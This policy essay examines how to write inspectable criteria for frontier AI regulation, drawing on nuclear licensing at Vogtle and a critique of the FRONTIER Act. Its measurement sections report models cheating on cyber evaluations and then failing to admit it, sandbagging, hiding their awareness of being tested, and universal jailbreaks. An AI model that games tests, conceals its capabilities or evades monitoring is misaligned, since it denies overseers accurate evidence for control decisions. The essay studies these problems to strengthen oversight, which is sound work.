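Entry 147 turns a goal into a number. The period from hour 72 to the end of day 7 lasts 96 hours, or 5,760 minutes. The next entry in the license requires each pump to deliver 100 gallons a minute to the main cooling tank and 35 to the spent fuel pool at the same time. The water needed is therefore:

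(100 + 35) × 5,760 = 777,600 gallons

The license doesn't show this calculation, but the result is only slightly below the required 780,000. An inspector can ignore the calculation and measure the tank. An empty tank would also pass, and keeping it full is left to the rules for operating plants, since the ITAAC stop binding the company once the NRC has made its finding.

Entry 227 is weaker. The inspector can fail the company if the report is missing or doesn't reach the required conclusion, but the criterion sets no standard for the analysis behind it. This is understandable, because nobody can test a finished power plant by shaking it, and engineers have established methods for calculating the effects of earthquakes. A similar criterion for AI ("a report exists and concludes that the model is safe") would be much less useful, since experts don't yet agree on how to do the analysis.

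Whenever the company completed an entry, it had to send the NRC a notice summarizing the method it had used, which had to be repeatable. The NRC did not accept a bare statement that the plant met the criterion. Its staff reviewed every notice and chose about 37% of the entries for inspection.

### Ten years at Vogtle

The NRC issued the license in February 2012 with 875 entries for Unit 3. When it made its finding on August 3, 2022, 398 remained, because the company had asked to merge some entries and delete duplicates. In their review of the experience for the NRC, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) write that an entry must be inspectable as written. Many of the disputes they describe arose because an entry failed one of the engineers' tests.

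One entry unnecessarily specified nitrogen for a test of the flow from a pressurized tank. The nitrogen system wasn't ready and compressed air would have worked, but the company had to request a license amendment and an exemption before it could use air. Several entries called for tests at "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow. The license never defined that term, so the company and the NRC disagreed about what it meant. They also disagreed about an entry on controlling access to the site. The company thought it had to show that the barriers were in place, while the NRC wanted proof that they worked. The company eventually tested them.

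An entry on temperature sensors was impossible to meet. It required inspecting the protective sheaths on the sensors' cables in the finished plant, but workers could install the sensors only after loading fuel, and the company could load fuel only after completing every entry. The NRC agreed to change the wording.

Precise numbers also caused trouble. The coating inside the containment had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, and one batch came in at 99.88. The company had to write an analysis to justify using it, and the NRC had to review that analysis. Nist and Lopez-Santiago suggest allowing a range around such figures. This helps with measurement error, but it also moves the threshold, so with a tolerance of one pound the same dispute would arise over a batch at 98.9. The NRC's other remedy, a category of minor findings, seems better because a trivial shortfall no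 longer received the same treatment as a serious one.

Inspectors also used precise criteria to find faults. The specification required one inch between safety-related cables and other cables inside the switchgear cabinets, and in 2021 inspectors found cables that were too close together. The NRC saw no immediate danger, because the reactor held no fuel and the company had to resolve the problem before loading any (NRC, 2021). In June 2022, six weeks before the final decision, inspectors found the same fault in the cables of four valves.

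Missing paperwork cost much more than disputed wording. "We have discovered incomplete and missing inspection records," Thomas Fanning, chief executive of the plant's parent company, said in early 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in startup of Vogtle AP1000s*. E&E News' *Plant Vogtle hits new delays; costs surge near $30B* reported that the company expected a three-to-six-month delay costing $920 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that monitors working for the state had found a backlog of thousands of incomplete reports, and that one monitor thought the backlog had added about $500 million in costs. Much of the equipment may have been sound, but the company could not prove it without the records.

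The records explain only a small part of the overall delay. Unit 3 should have been running in 2016, according to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*, but entered commercial operation in July 2023. Georgia Power's *Twenty-sixth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2022) lists low productivity, repairs to faulty work and the pandemic as other causes. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC's own work caused no unnecessary delay. The agency was judging itself, but it did make its decision five days after the company reported the last entry complete. The process was still laborious. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, who managed the ITAAC for the company, counted 143,000 hours of inspection (about 70 years of work for one person) and 215 approved changes and exemptions for the two units.

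An AI regulator could copy the most useful feature of ITAAC, which is that the company and the regulator know the pass mark before anyone has seen a result. The NRC published standard entries for future reactors in 2016, and an AI regulator could likewise write standard clauses once, then settle the figures for each model before its tests begin. However, it could not spend ten years on each model, and its criteria would have to stay in force after release because developers keep changing their models.

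### Two passages of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains few criteria of this kind. Its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Private verifiers would apply the standard to the largest developers.

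With benefits *B*, and a catastrophe that has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, the standard amounts to:

*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B* ÷ *H*

Suppose the developer anticipates benefits of $20 billion, and a verifier considers an accident that kills 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the harm is $100 billion, and the model passes if the accident's probability is below 20%. Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of 10,000 deaths. Another verifier, considering a pandemic that kills ten million, would put the harm at $100 trillion and the limit at 0.02%. Both verifiers would be applying the definition correctly. The developer could also double its permitted risk by doubling its forecast of the benefits.

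Weighing benefits against risks can be reasonable, since a law that ignored benefits might ban a very useful model because of a tiny risk. Drug regulators do this with clinical trials that measure both, but the bill does not specify who anticipates the benefits, over what period, or whether the developer's profits count. It also compares totals, so a developer whose model's benefits already outweigh the risk could refuse a $1 million safeguard that would halve that risk.

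An inspector could therefore hardly fail a company on the definition, and a company that did fail would face no fine under the bill. A very large developer can be fined for not hiring a verifier, denying it access or not submitting reports, but not for falling short of the acceptable level or ignoring the verifier's recommendations. The government could still issue an emergency order if the danger were imminent. The list of punishable violations also seems to contain a drafting error. It includes a subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which imposes no duty on developers, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep assessment reports for five years.

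The other passage requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must include "information relating to how" the developer does nine things, such as setting risk thresholds, responding to incidents and securing unpublished model weights. An inspector could fail a company that published no framework by the deadline, left out one of the nine topics or excluded one of its frontier models. The inspector could also fail a company that promised to encrypt its weights and then didn't.

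The inspector could not fail a company for publishing too little detail. The sentence "We protect our weights with industry-leading security" would meet a requirement to publish information relating to how a developer secures its weights. Because the company must comply with whatever it publishes, its lawyers have a good reason to prefer that sentence to a detailed one. The annual audit would make little difference, since the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework.

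The Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and these could supply what the bill lacks. Congress could also do much of the work itself in one sentence:

> For each topic, the framework shall state what the developer will do and by when, what result will count as success, and which record will show that result.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found similar gaps in a legislative blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Khan argues that a duty to publish reports needs a list of fields, a timetable, a place to file and someone to settle disputes about redactions. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of this demand by requiring developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact.

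### Three duties rewritten

The following clauses are illustrations, and all their figures are placeholders. The weights clause combines a design standard with a test that an inspector can finish in an hour.

> *Illustration: protection of model weights*
>
> (1) A large frontier developer shall control every copy of a frontier model's weights, including backups and contractors' copies. The duty starts when the model's training passes 10^26 operations and ends when the developer publishes the weights or deletes the last copy. (2) The developer shall encrypt every stored copy. Its combined storage systems shall need at least 30 days to send out one full copy. No account may read the weights until two named security officers have approved it in writing. (3) The developer meets this requirement if its register lists every copy the inspector finds, if every account in the access log had both approvals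 before it first read the weights, and if no more than 1/720 of a dummy file the size of the weights leaves the storage systems in one hour. (4) The inspector shall make these checks every six months, on a date the inspector chooses. (5) The developer shall keep the register, the approvals and the access log for five years. (6) In an emergency, one officer may approve an account for 24 hours. The developer shall notify the regulator the same day. (7) A developer that fails a check shall correct the fault within 14 days. It shall pay up to $1 million for each further day.

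The fraction is 1/720 because 30 days contain 720 hours. The clause includes the words "taken together" because a thief could otherwise copy a different part of the weights from each of 1,000 systems and finish in 43 minutes. The limit covers only storage. The servers that answer users' questions also hold the weights, but they need a separate rule because a service that sends out a billion two-kilobyte answers a day transmits two terabytes, which may be as much as the weights themselves.

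METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also includes encryption and limits on access, but it applies its security measures only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one already public. The illustration omits the exemption because an inspector would first have to determine which model is more capable.

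For incident reports, the main difficulty is deciding when the clock starts. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. on Monday, an engineer reads it at 9 a.m., the security team confirms a theft at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, and the company's lawyers agree at 10 a.m. on Friday. The deadline could fall anywhere from 2 a.m. on Thursday to 10 a.m. the following Monday, depending on which event counts as the developer learning the facts. The "reasonable belief" standard stops a company from ignoring obvious evidence, but the inspector still has to reconstruct what people knew.

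The definition of "incident" matters as much. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident but does not define the term. Khan points out that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law on the subject.

> *Illustration: incident report within 72 hours*
>
> (1) This section applies to every frontier developer and to every frontier model that it trains, tests, uses or offers to others. An incident occurs when anyone reads, changes or copies model weights without approval, when a model connects to a computer outside the environment that the developer assigned to it, or when a model disables a monitoring or shutdown system.
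>
> (2) The 72 hours begin when an automatic alarm signals a possible incident, when an employee or contractor reports one to a supervisor or the security team, or when an outsider's warning reaches the developer's published address, whichever happens first.
>
> (3) Within the 72 hours the developer shall either send the regulator a report with the time, the model, the systems affected and the steps taken so far, or record why no incident occurred. A named officer shall sign that record.
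>
> (4) Within seven days after each test of a model, the developer shall search the network logs for connections outside the test environment.
>
> (5) The developer shall enter every alarm, report and warning in a register, keep the register for five years and send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the register each day.
>
> (6) The developer meets this requirement if every entry has a report or a signed record made within the 72 hours, and if it has searched the logs of every test on time.
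>
> (7) Twice a year the inspector shall compare the register with the original alarms and messages from a week that the inspector chooses, and shall stage one false incident without warning.
>
> (8) A court may allow a later report if an early one would endanger a criminal investigation.
>
> (9) The developer shall pay up to $1 million for each day that a report, record or search is late.

The register shows when the time limit started. The developer sends a digital fingerprint of the register, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer later backdates an entry, the register will no longer match the code it sent. The fingerprint cannot reveal a warning that nobody entered, so the inspector also looks at the original messages.

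Paragraph 4 is included because a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives it a reason not to look for incidents. A 72-hour rule alone would have been useless during the three months when Anthropic had not noticed its earliest break-in. The clause's drawback is a large number of false alarms, each of which needs a signature. A developer could reduce that number by making its alarms less sensitive, so the regulator would have to monitor the alarm settings too.

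The last duty refines the test with secret biology questions:

> *Illustration: safeguard test before release*
>
> (1) A large frontier developer shall not release a frontier model, or a substantial modification of one, unless that version passed this test in the previous 30 days.
>
> (2) A testing firm chosen by the regulator shall test the model with the safeguards and settings that users will have. The firm shall give the model 500 secret requests for help with biological weapons and 200 harmless biology questions. It may rephrase each request up to ten times.
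>
> (3) Two biologists shall grade each answer separately, and a third shall settle disagreements. The model passes if it gives usable help with no more than two of the secret requests and properly answers at least 190 of the harmless questions.
>
> (4) Before the test, the developer shall send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model and its safeguards. The inspector shall compare it with the released version.
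>
> (5) The firm shall keep every request, answer and grade for five years and send the regulator the results of every attempt, including failures.
>
> (6) The developer may release a repair for a security flaw before taking a new test if the repair leaves the weights unchanged and the developer takes the test within seven days.
>
> (7) After a failure, the developer shall change the model or its safeguards before it takes the test again, with new requests. A developer that releases a model without a pass shall withdraw it and pay up to $1 million for each day of release.

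The number of requests such a test needs depends on how rare a failure it has to detect. Paragraph 7 addresses repeated attempts. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer allowed five attempts has a 41% chance of at least one pass. The fingerprint prevents a developer from testing a cautious version of the model and selling another.

The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach. It requires a developer to publish the results of its own risk assessments before or when it deploys a model. An inspector could fail a company that published nothing or knowingly misreported the results, but not one that published alarming results and deployed the model anyway.

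### Definitions that open and close gaps

The safeguard clause depends on its definitions of "release" and "substantial modification", which a developer could exploit to avoid the test. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. A company could open a model to a million people as a "research preview", collect their feedback and argue that this was evaluation. Use by the company's own staff does not count as deployment, so it would not trigger the public report due before deployment. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A duty that starts with deployment could not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

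A narrower exception would be easier to check:

> "Release" means giving access to a model to anyone outside a list of at most 200 named people who build or test it, whether or not they work for the developer.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later training towards the total. A model trained with 0.7 × 10^26 operations in a first run and 0.5 × 10^26 in further training is therefore covered, although neither run reaches the threshold. This stops developers from avoiding the law by splitting up the training. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train equally capable models, and those that fall below the threshold would not be covered. The bill requires officials to consider such advances when they review the threshold, but it only allows them to raise it.

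*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces how California legislators changed the definition of a covered model in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models above 10^26 operations, or models likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The final version covered only models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train. The early version therefore included efficient but powerful models, which the final version exempted if they were cheap to train. But an inspector can check computation and cost from records, whereas "likely to perform as well" invites an argument about benchmarks. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations are covered, and lets the Commission designate others that are equally capable. An inspector can easily check whether a model has been designated, though its developer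 may well dispute the Commission's decision.

"Substantial modification" is the weakest of the FRONTIER Act's definitions. It means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because a developer that sees no need for an assessment can conclude that it has made no substantial modification. Read literally, the definition also omits changes to the model itself. If a developer trained a model to be much better at hacking and offered it under the same name in the same way, whether it was "new" would be open to dispute. The Commerce Department would have to write criteria within 180 days.

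METR's example framework offers better raw material, because it ties fresh evaluations to events that leave a record, such as a new phase of training, a new tool or access for a new team. A definition could do the same:

> "Substantial modification" means any of these changes since the model last passed a safeguard test: further training that uses, in total, more than 1% of the computation already spent on the model; a new tool that lets the model run code or use the internet; a change to any safeguard; or publication of any of the model's weights.

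Without the words "taken together", a developer could make twenty updates of 0.9% each and never repeat the test. The 1% limit is still a compromise, because a small amount of training can change a model's behavior sharply. A regulator would therefore probably want at least a shortened test after any change to the weights.

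## What can be measured, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Whenever drafters put a figure in a clause, they assume that someone can measure the quantity it refers to. They have eight main quantities to choose from. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training run | Better algorithms, and abilities that come from tools or longer reasoning | Hours, with the records |
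| Spending | Price of the training run | Cheap models that are very capable | Hours, if the price per chip is settled |
| Capability score | Success on a set of tasks | Abilities that the tester fails to bring out or the model conceals | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Human-uplift trial | How much a model helps people do something dangerous | Experts, and models newer than the trial | Months |
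| Safeguard failure rate | Share of dangerous requests that get through | Attackers who learn from each refusal | Days to weeks |
| Security level for weights | The kind of attacker the defenses should stop | Attackers whom no test team can imitate | Days for a list of controls, weeks for a staged attack |
| Incident count | Harmful events that someone noticed | Everything else that went wrong | Hours to read, weeks to look for gaps |
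| Response time | Speed after an alarm | The time before the alarm | Hours, with a staged incident |

The criteria near the top are generally easy to check but provide little evidence about danger. The trials and tests in the middle measure danger more directly, but two competent testers can get different results.

### Computation and spending

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, so it knows early whether a law will apply. Afterwards an inspector can check the total calculated from chips and training time against a second estimate, based on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learned from):

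*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reports that its chips ran at 35% of their peak and performed 0.91 × 10^26 operations, the first figure is about a third higher than the second, and the inspector can ask why. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, this estimate counts only those parameters.

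The link between total training compute and danger is much less clear. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that a training run a thousand times smaller could be just as worrying with different data. If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations three years later using 1.25 × 10^25.

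Spending has similar weaknesses and is harder to measure. California's SB 1047 would have measured its $100 million threshold at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A run on 20,000 chips for 150 days uses 72 million chip-hours, which cost $101 million at $1.40 an hour and $94 million at $1.30, so the developer's choice of price would decide whether the law applied. A regulator could remove that choice by publishing a price each quarter. Even then, as chips get cheaper, developers could do more computation without reaching a fixed dollar threshold, and the law would gradually stop covering models as large as those it once covered.

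### Capability scores

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards are required. It is more directly related to danger than a compute threshold is, but applying it requires someone to turn a description such as "able to attack a company's network" into a score.

A model's score depends on how much testing is done. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability using simulated computer networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these networks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of failing three times in a row, so a tester who made only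 three attempts might have reported that the model lacked the ability. Even with ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Test results also depend on how much text a model may read and write. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast models improve at hacking tasks. Shah explains that the cap makes models comparable but understates what they can do, and AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $12,500 with the lower limit and $500,000 with the higher one. A well-funded attacker might spend the larger amount, so a regulator that pays for the cheaper test learns only the least the model can do.

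The software set-up used to run a test also affects the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, when people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A legal threshold of 75% on the standard set-up would therefore have covered Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's. If OpenAI had been allowed to use its own set-up, both models would have exceeded the threshold.

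Models can also score too high by cheating. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, by looking up answers online, getting around network restrictions or probing the test software (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When AISI asked them about it, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI used another model and manual review to find the cheating, and treats its results as a lower bound because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

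Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. In a 2026 risk report, summarized in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged that a model might sandbag on its own initiative or because a person, possibly someone working for the developer, told it to. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz wondered about sandbagging in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The scores alone cannot show whether the model was less capable or held back. OpenAI still placed it in the "High" category for biological and chemical capabilities, so the lower scores did not lead to weaker safeguards.

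A verifiable capability criterion therefore has to fix the conditions of the test as well as the score:

> The tester shall run each task ten times, with at least 100 million tokens per attempt and the best tools known to the tester or the developer. The tester shall read the record of every successful attempt and exclude any that depended on cheating.

Deciding which tools are the "best tools known" still takes judgment, but the tester could list the tools it tried, and a second tester could repeat the work.

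### Thresholds that models overtake

A fixed score threshold can lose its meaning within months. In March, every model scored far below 50% on ARC-AGI-3, but by November at least two had passed that mark. Once all the leading models score near the maximum, the test cannot show which is more capable.

Forecasts of when this will happen are unreliable. In November 2025 AISI estimated that performance on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models had exceeded that trend. A regulator that set a threshold at eight times the current level, which is three doublings away, would expect 24 months to prepare under the first estimate but only about 14 under the second.

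The highest achievable score on a test may also be unknown. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, but some of the problems have no solution. If only 500 were solvable, the model's real score would be 68% instead of 39%. A drafter using such a test should first have experts confirm that every problem can be solved.

Other thresholds are hard to apply because the measurement is uncertain. Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards if its models double the speed of its AI research. The company estimated that Mythos 5.2 increased that speed by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that 32 of 100 recalculations gave a factor of two or more. These results would not trigger a rule that applies when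 the central estimate reaches two, but they would trigger one that applies unless the developer can rule out a factor of two.

The policy's threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic observes "or expects", and the day after the release the company disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A law should state which end of the interval counts. For a severe risk it should probably be the upper end, because an imprecise measurement then wouldn't help a developer avoid the duty, while a more precise one could.

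### Models that suspect a test

Relying on capability scores or measures of behavior means assuming that a model acts in a test as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how often it acted on that possibility.

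Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and had 12 models classify them. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model in each company's family scored highest.

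These scores also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues found that which AI model had produced a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, enough to change the ranking of the models under study. Questions that drew out one model's awareness very well could work barely better than chance on another. A legal limit on evaluation awareness would be meaningless without a detailed standard method for measuring it.

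Reading what a model writes is an even weaker check. In AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions, so counting only open remarks would have suggested that evaluation awareness was declining.

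The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. This could mean that simulations understate the danger. But the study did not assign suspicion at random, and an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated evaluation, but then followed the unsafe instruction.

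OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seem to have depended heavily on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The match between test and real situations was only approximate, and six models is a small sample.

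A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. It could instead require the comparison that OpenAI made, using anonymized records of real use. This is possible only for a model already in use, even if only by the developer's own staff.

An evaluation may produce no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. It also cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before, so the evaluator may have been overcautious. A law that requires an outside assessment before release has to provide for inconclusive results. Developers would benefit from models that are hard to test if an inconclusive result counted as a pass, but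 a company might have to delay a safe model if it counted as a failure and the law accepted no other evidence.

### Trials with people

A human-uplift trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous or closely related task with a model than without it. This is closer to the actual concern than any score from testing the model alone, because an attacker has to understand the model's advice and carry it out.

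*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into a group of 77 who could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and a group of 76 who had the internet but no AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no protocols or training except for safety, and the people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

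The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign of a benefit on this outcome, but its result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

The uncertainty is large because so few people succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had. A developer could therefore meet a requirement to show no significant uplift by running a trial that was too small. A better requirement would limit the upper end of the confidence interval, for example to less than a twofold increase, which this trial's interval exceeded.

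The result also depends on which outcome and which participants are counted. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). A legal requirement should demand that the main outcome be registered in advance, as it was in Hong and colleagues' study, so that researchers cannot choose the most convenient one afterwards.

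Trials are slow and expensive. The 39 four-hour sessions took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time, and the results appeared in February 2026, after the developers had newer models. An eight-week trial may already take longer than the gap between releases, so running one before every release is impractical. A regulator could require a trial each year and use quicker tests in between.

Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 was quicker, giving participants 16 hours with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But there was no comparison group to check this estimate against. Mowshowitz also asked what higher figure would have led Anthropic to a different decision. Without an answer, there is no acceptance criterion for judging the 15-day figure.

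### How often a safeguard fails

A small number of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, although a limit on failures, as in the test with secret biology questions, looks like the easiest measure to write into law.

Suppose the law requires a safeguard to fail on fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. If each request independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that none of *n* requests does is:

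(1 − *p*)^*n*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test must be long enough that a safeguard with a rate of exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Since 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it, the test needs 299 requests with no failures. If the law tolerates one failure, the chance of passing becomes:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

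This falls below 5% at 473 requests.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failures in 299 | Chance of passing with at most one in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Both tests are equally likely to fail a safeguard at the legal limit, but the shorter one more often fails safeguards that comply with the law. A safeguard with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the legal limit, would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time. One at 0.5%, which also complies, would fail it 78% of the time. The longer test makes fewer of these mistakes but requires more requests and more grading.

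Choosing round numbers for a test can make it look stricter than it is. A test that allows two failures in 500 requests appears to limit the failure rate to 0.4%, but a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would pass it 12% of the time. With two failures allowed, the tester would need 628 requests to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. If the test allows two failures in only 50 requests, a safeguard with a true failure rate of about 12% could still pass.

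Grading time rises quickly as limits get stricter. If two biologists spend ten minutes each on every answer, 299 answers take about 100 hours. Testing a limit of 0.01% takes almost 30,000 requests and 10,000 hours of grading. A developer could use a model as the grader, but then the tester would have to measure the model's errors too.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the result of one request does not change the chances of another. This can fail even without a clever attacker. Suppose a test of 300 requests really consists of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5. The test then contains only about as much information as 55 independent requests:

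300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

With no failures, it shows that the rate is below about 5%, not 1%.

Real attackers make the problem worse because they learn. When a model refuses a request, an attacker can change the wording, split the question into harmless-looking parts or ask someone else what worked. A safeguard might block all 299 requests in a test, but once somebody finds a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules), it could fail on nearly every request from anyone who knows the method. The test measured the failure rate correctly, but only for requests that didn't use this method.

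An alternative is to measure how long skilled attackers need to break a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. This measure is more realistic than a fixed list of requests because attackers can adapt.

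But if search times vary like waiting times for random events, a single search that took ten hours is compatible with an average anywhere from under three hours to nearly 400. Ten separate teams with an average of ten hours would narrow the range to about 6 to 21 hours. The result would also depend on the teams' skill and their access to AI assistance, so a regulator would have to repeat the test as attackers improve. A law could combine the methods by using fixed requests to catch ordinary failures and several paid teams to look for a general one.

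### Weight security and incidents

Security levels grade a developer's defenses by the kind of attacker they should stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, proposed five levels. Defenses at the first level should stop amateurs, and those at the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The scale gives drafters a clear goal, but an inspector cannot test a developer's defenses against a real attack by a foreign intelligence service. The inspector can check a list of controls for each level in a few days. A staged attack tests more directly whether the weights can be stolen. It often finds holes, but failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none. If one team fails to steal the weights, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 95%. If ten independent teams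 fail, it could still be as high as 26%. These figures use the same formula as the safeguard test and apply only to teams as good as the ones the developer faced.

A single grade can also hide a weak point. A developer with level 4 encryption and level 2 staff vetting has level 2 security against a thief who bribes an employee. The overall grade should therefore match the weakest control, not the average.

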